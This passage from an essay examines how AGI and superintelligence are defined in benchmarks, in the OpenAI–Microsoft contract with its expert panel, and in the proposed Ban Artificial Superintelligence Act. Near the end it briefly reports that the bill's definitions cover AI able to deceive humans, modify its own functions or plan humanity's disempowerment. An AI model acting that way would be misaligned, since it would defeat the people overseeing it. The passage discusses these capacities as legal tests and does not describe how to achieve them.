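Majumdar's framework includes both the average score and the level a system reaches on all but a small share of tasks. Suppose one system scores 100 on 90% of tasks and zero on the rest, while another scores 80 on every task. The first has the higher average, 90 to the second's 80. But the highest level the first reaches on at least 95% of tasks is zero, while the second still reaches 80.

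Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. How much this matters depends on the kind of change. If a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on 99%, replacing tasks cannot make it fail unless more than 4% of them are replaced. Slightly rewording every task could lower its success rate more, because it affects all of them at once.

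He also shows that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. But a benchmark only has to be right with high probability, and employers have never had a perfect test for people either.

Of these alternatives, Majumdar's definition is the most transparent about the criterion problem, because it makes the criterion part of the claim without choosing one. It amounts to advice to state the criterion, the tasks and the resources. A company that followed it would make a claim similar to the first wording in the table of claims.

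### Contracts and laws

When a contract or criminal law uses a term, someone has to decide whether it applies, even if people leave it undefined in conversation. For a time, a great deal of money depended on the decision of an expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, once the panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted only until AGI.

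A panel is a sensible way to end a dispute, but it does not create agreement. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would say that a system is AGI, and the companies pick five of them at random. About 68% of such panels would vote yes, and the other 32% would vote no on the same system. With that much money at stake, each company would have had good reason to care who was on the panel. The October announcement did not include a definition for the panel to apply, and in February 2026, according to Willison, the companies said only that the definition in their contract was unchanged.

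Fletcher and Khan note that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness even when the technology doesn't change. They also describe Elon Musk's court filings against OpenAI, in which he claimed that GPT-4, GPT-4T and GPT-4o had already achieved a form of AGI. On GDPval, whose standard is closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, GPT-4o later scored 12.5% against professionals, far below parity.

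The panel has no role in the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology achieves. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's executives suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, but none of the published terms depended on whether they were right.

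On the day of that launch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make a similar verdict a matter of criminal law. The bill's full text was not yet available, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people at a broad range of mental work, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

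Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human level, but this wording would also outlaw AI that only matched people. OpenAI's executives were therefore celebrating almost the same thing the sponsors wanted to ban.

The threshold may have changed by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds" and omits "match". If these reports follow the bill's text closely, a system exactly at human level would now be legal, but no existing benchmark could reliably distinguish it from one slightly above that level.

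Neither version specifies which humans count or how broad the range must be. A prosecutor could point out that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval, and a defence lawyer could reply that it succeeded on 6% of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This ambiguity is worse in a criminal law than in a press release, because developers need to know whether a system is illegal before they build it. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI under the old contract, but a developer would have a strong reason to deny it under the Act.

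The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which rely less on comparisons with people. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Each should be easier to test for than human-level AI because it is closer to a single activity.

The six capacities in the bill still need thresholds. One is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. The article concedes that people could argue over whether doubling counts as "greatly". But it points out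 that the bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which would already make those models illegal under the bill.

That conclusion depends on how much of the research a system has to automate. If running experiments is enough, current models qualify. If the system also has to choose which experiments are worth running, a court would need to decide whether it chooses well, and scientists often disagree about that when they review one another's work.

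Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it.
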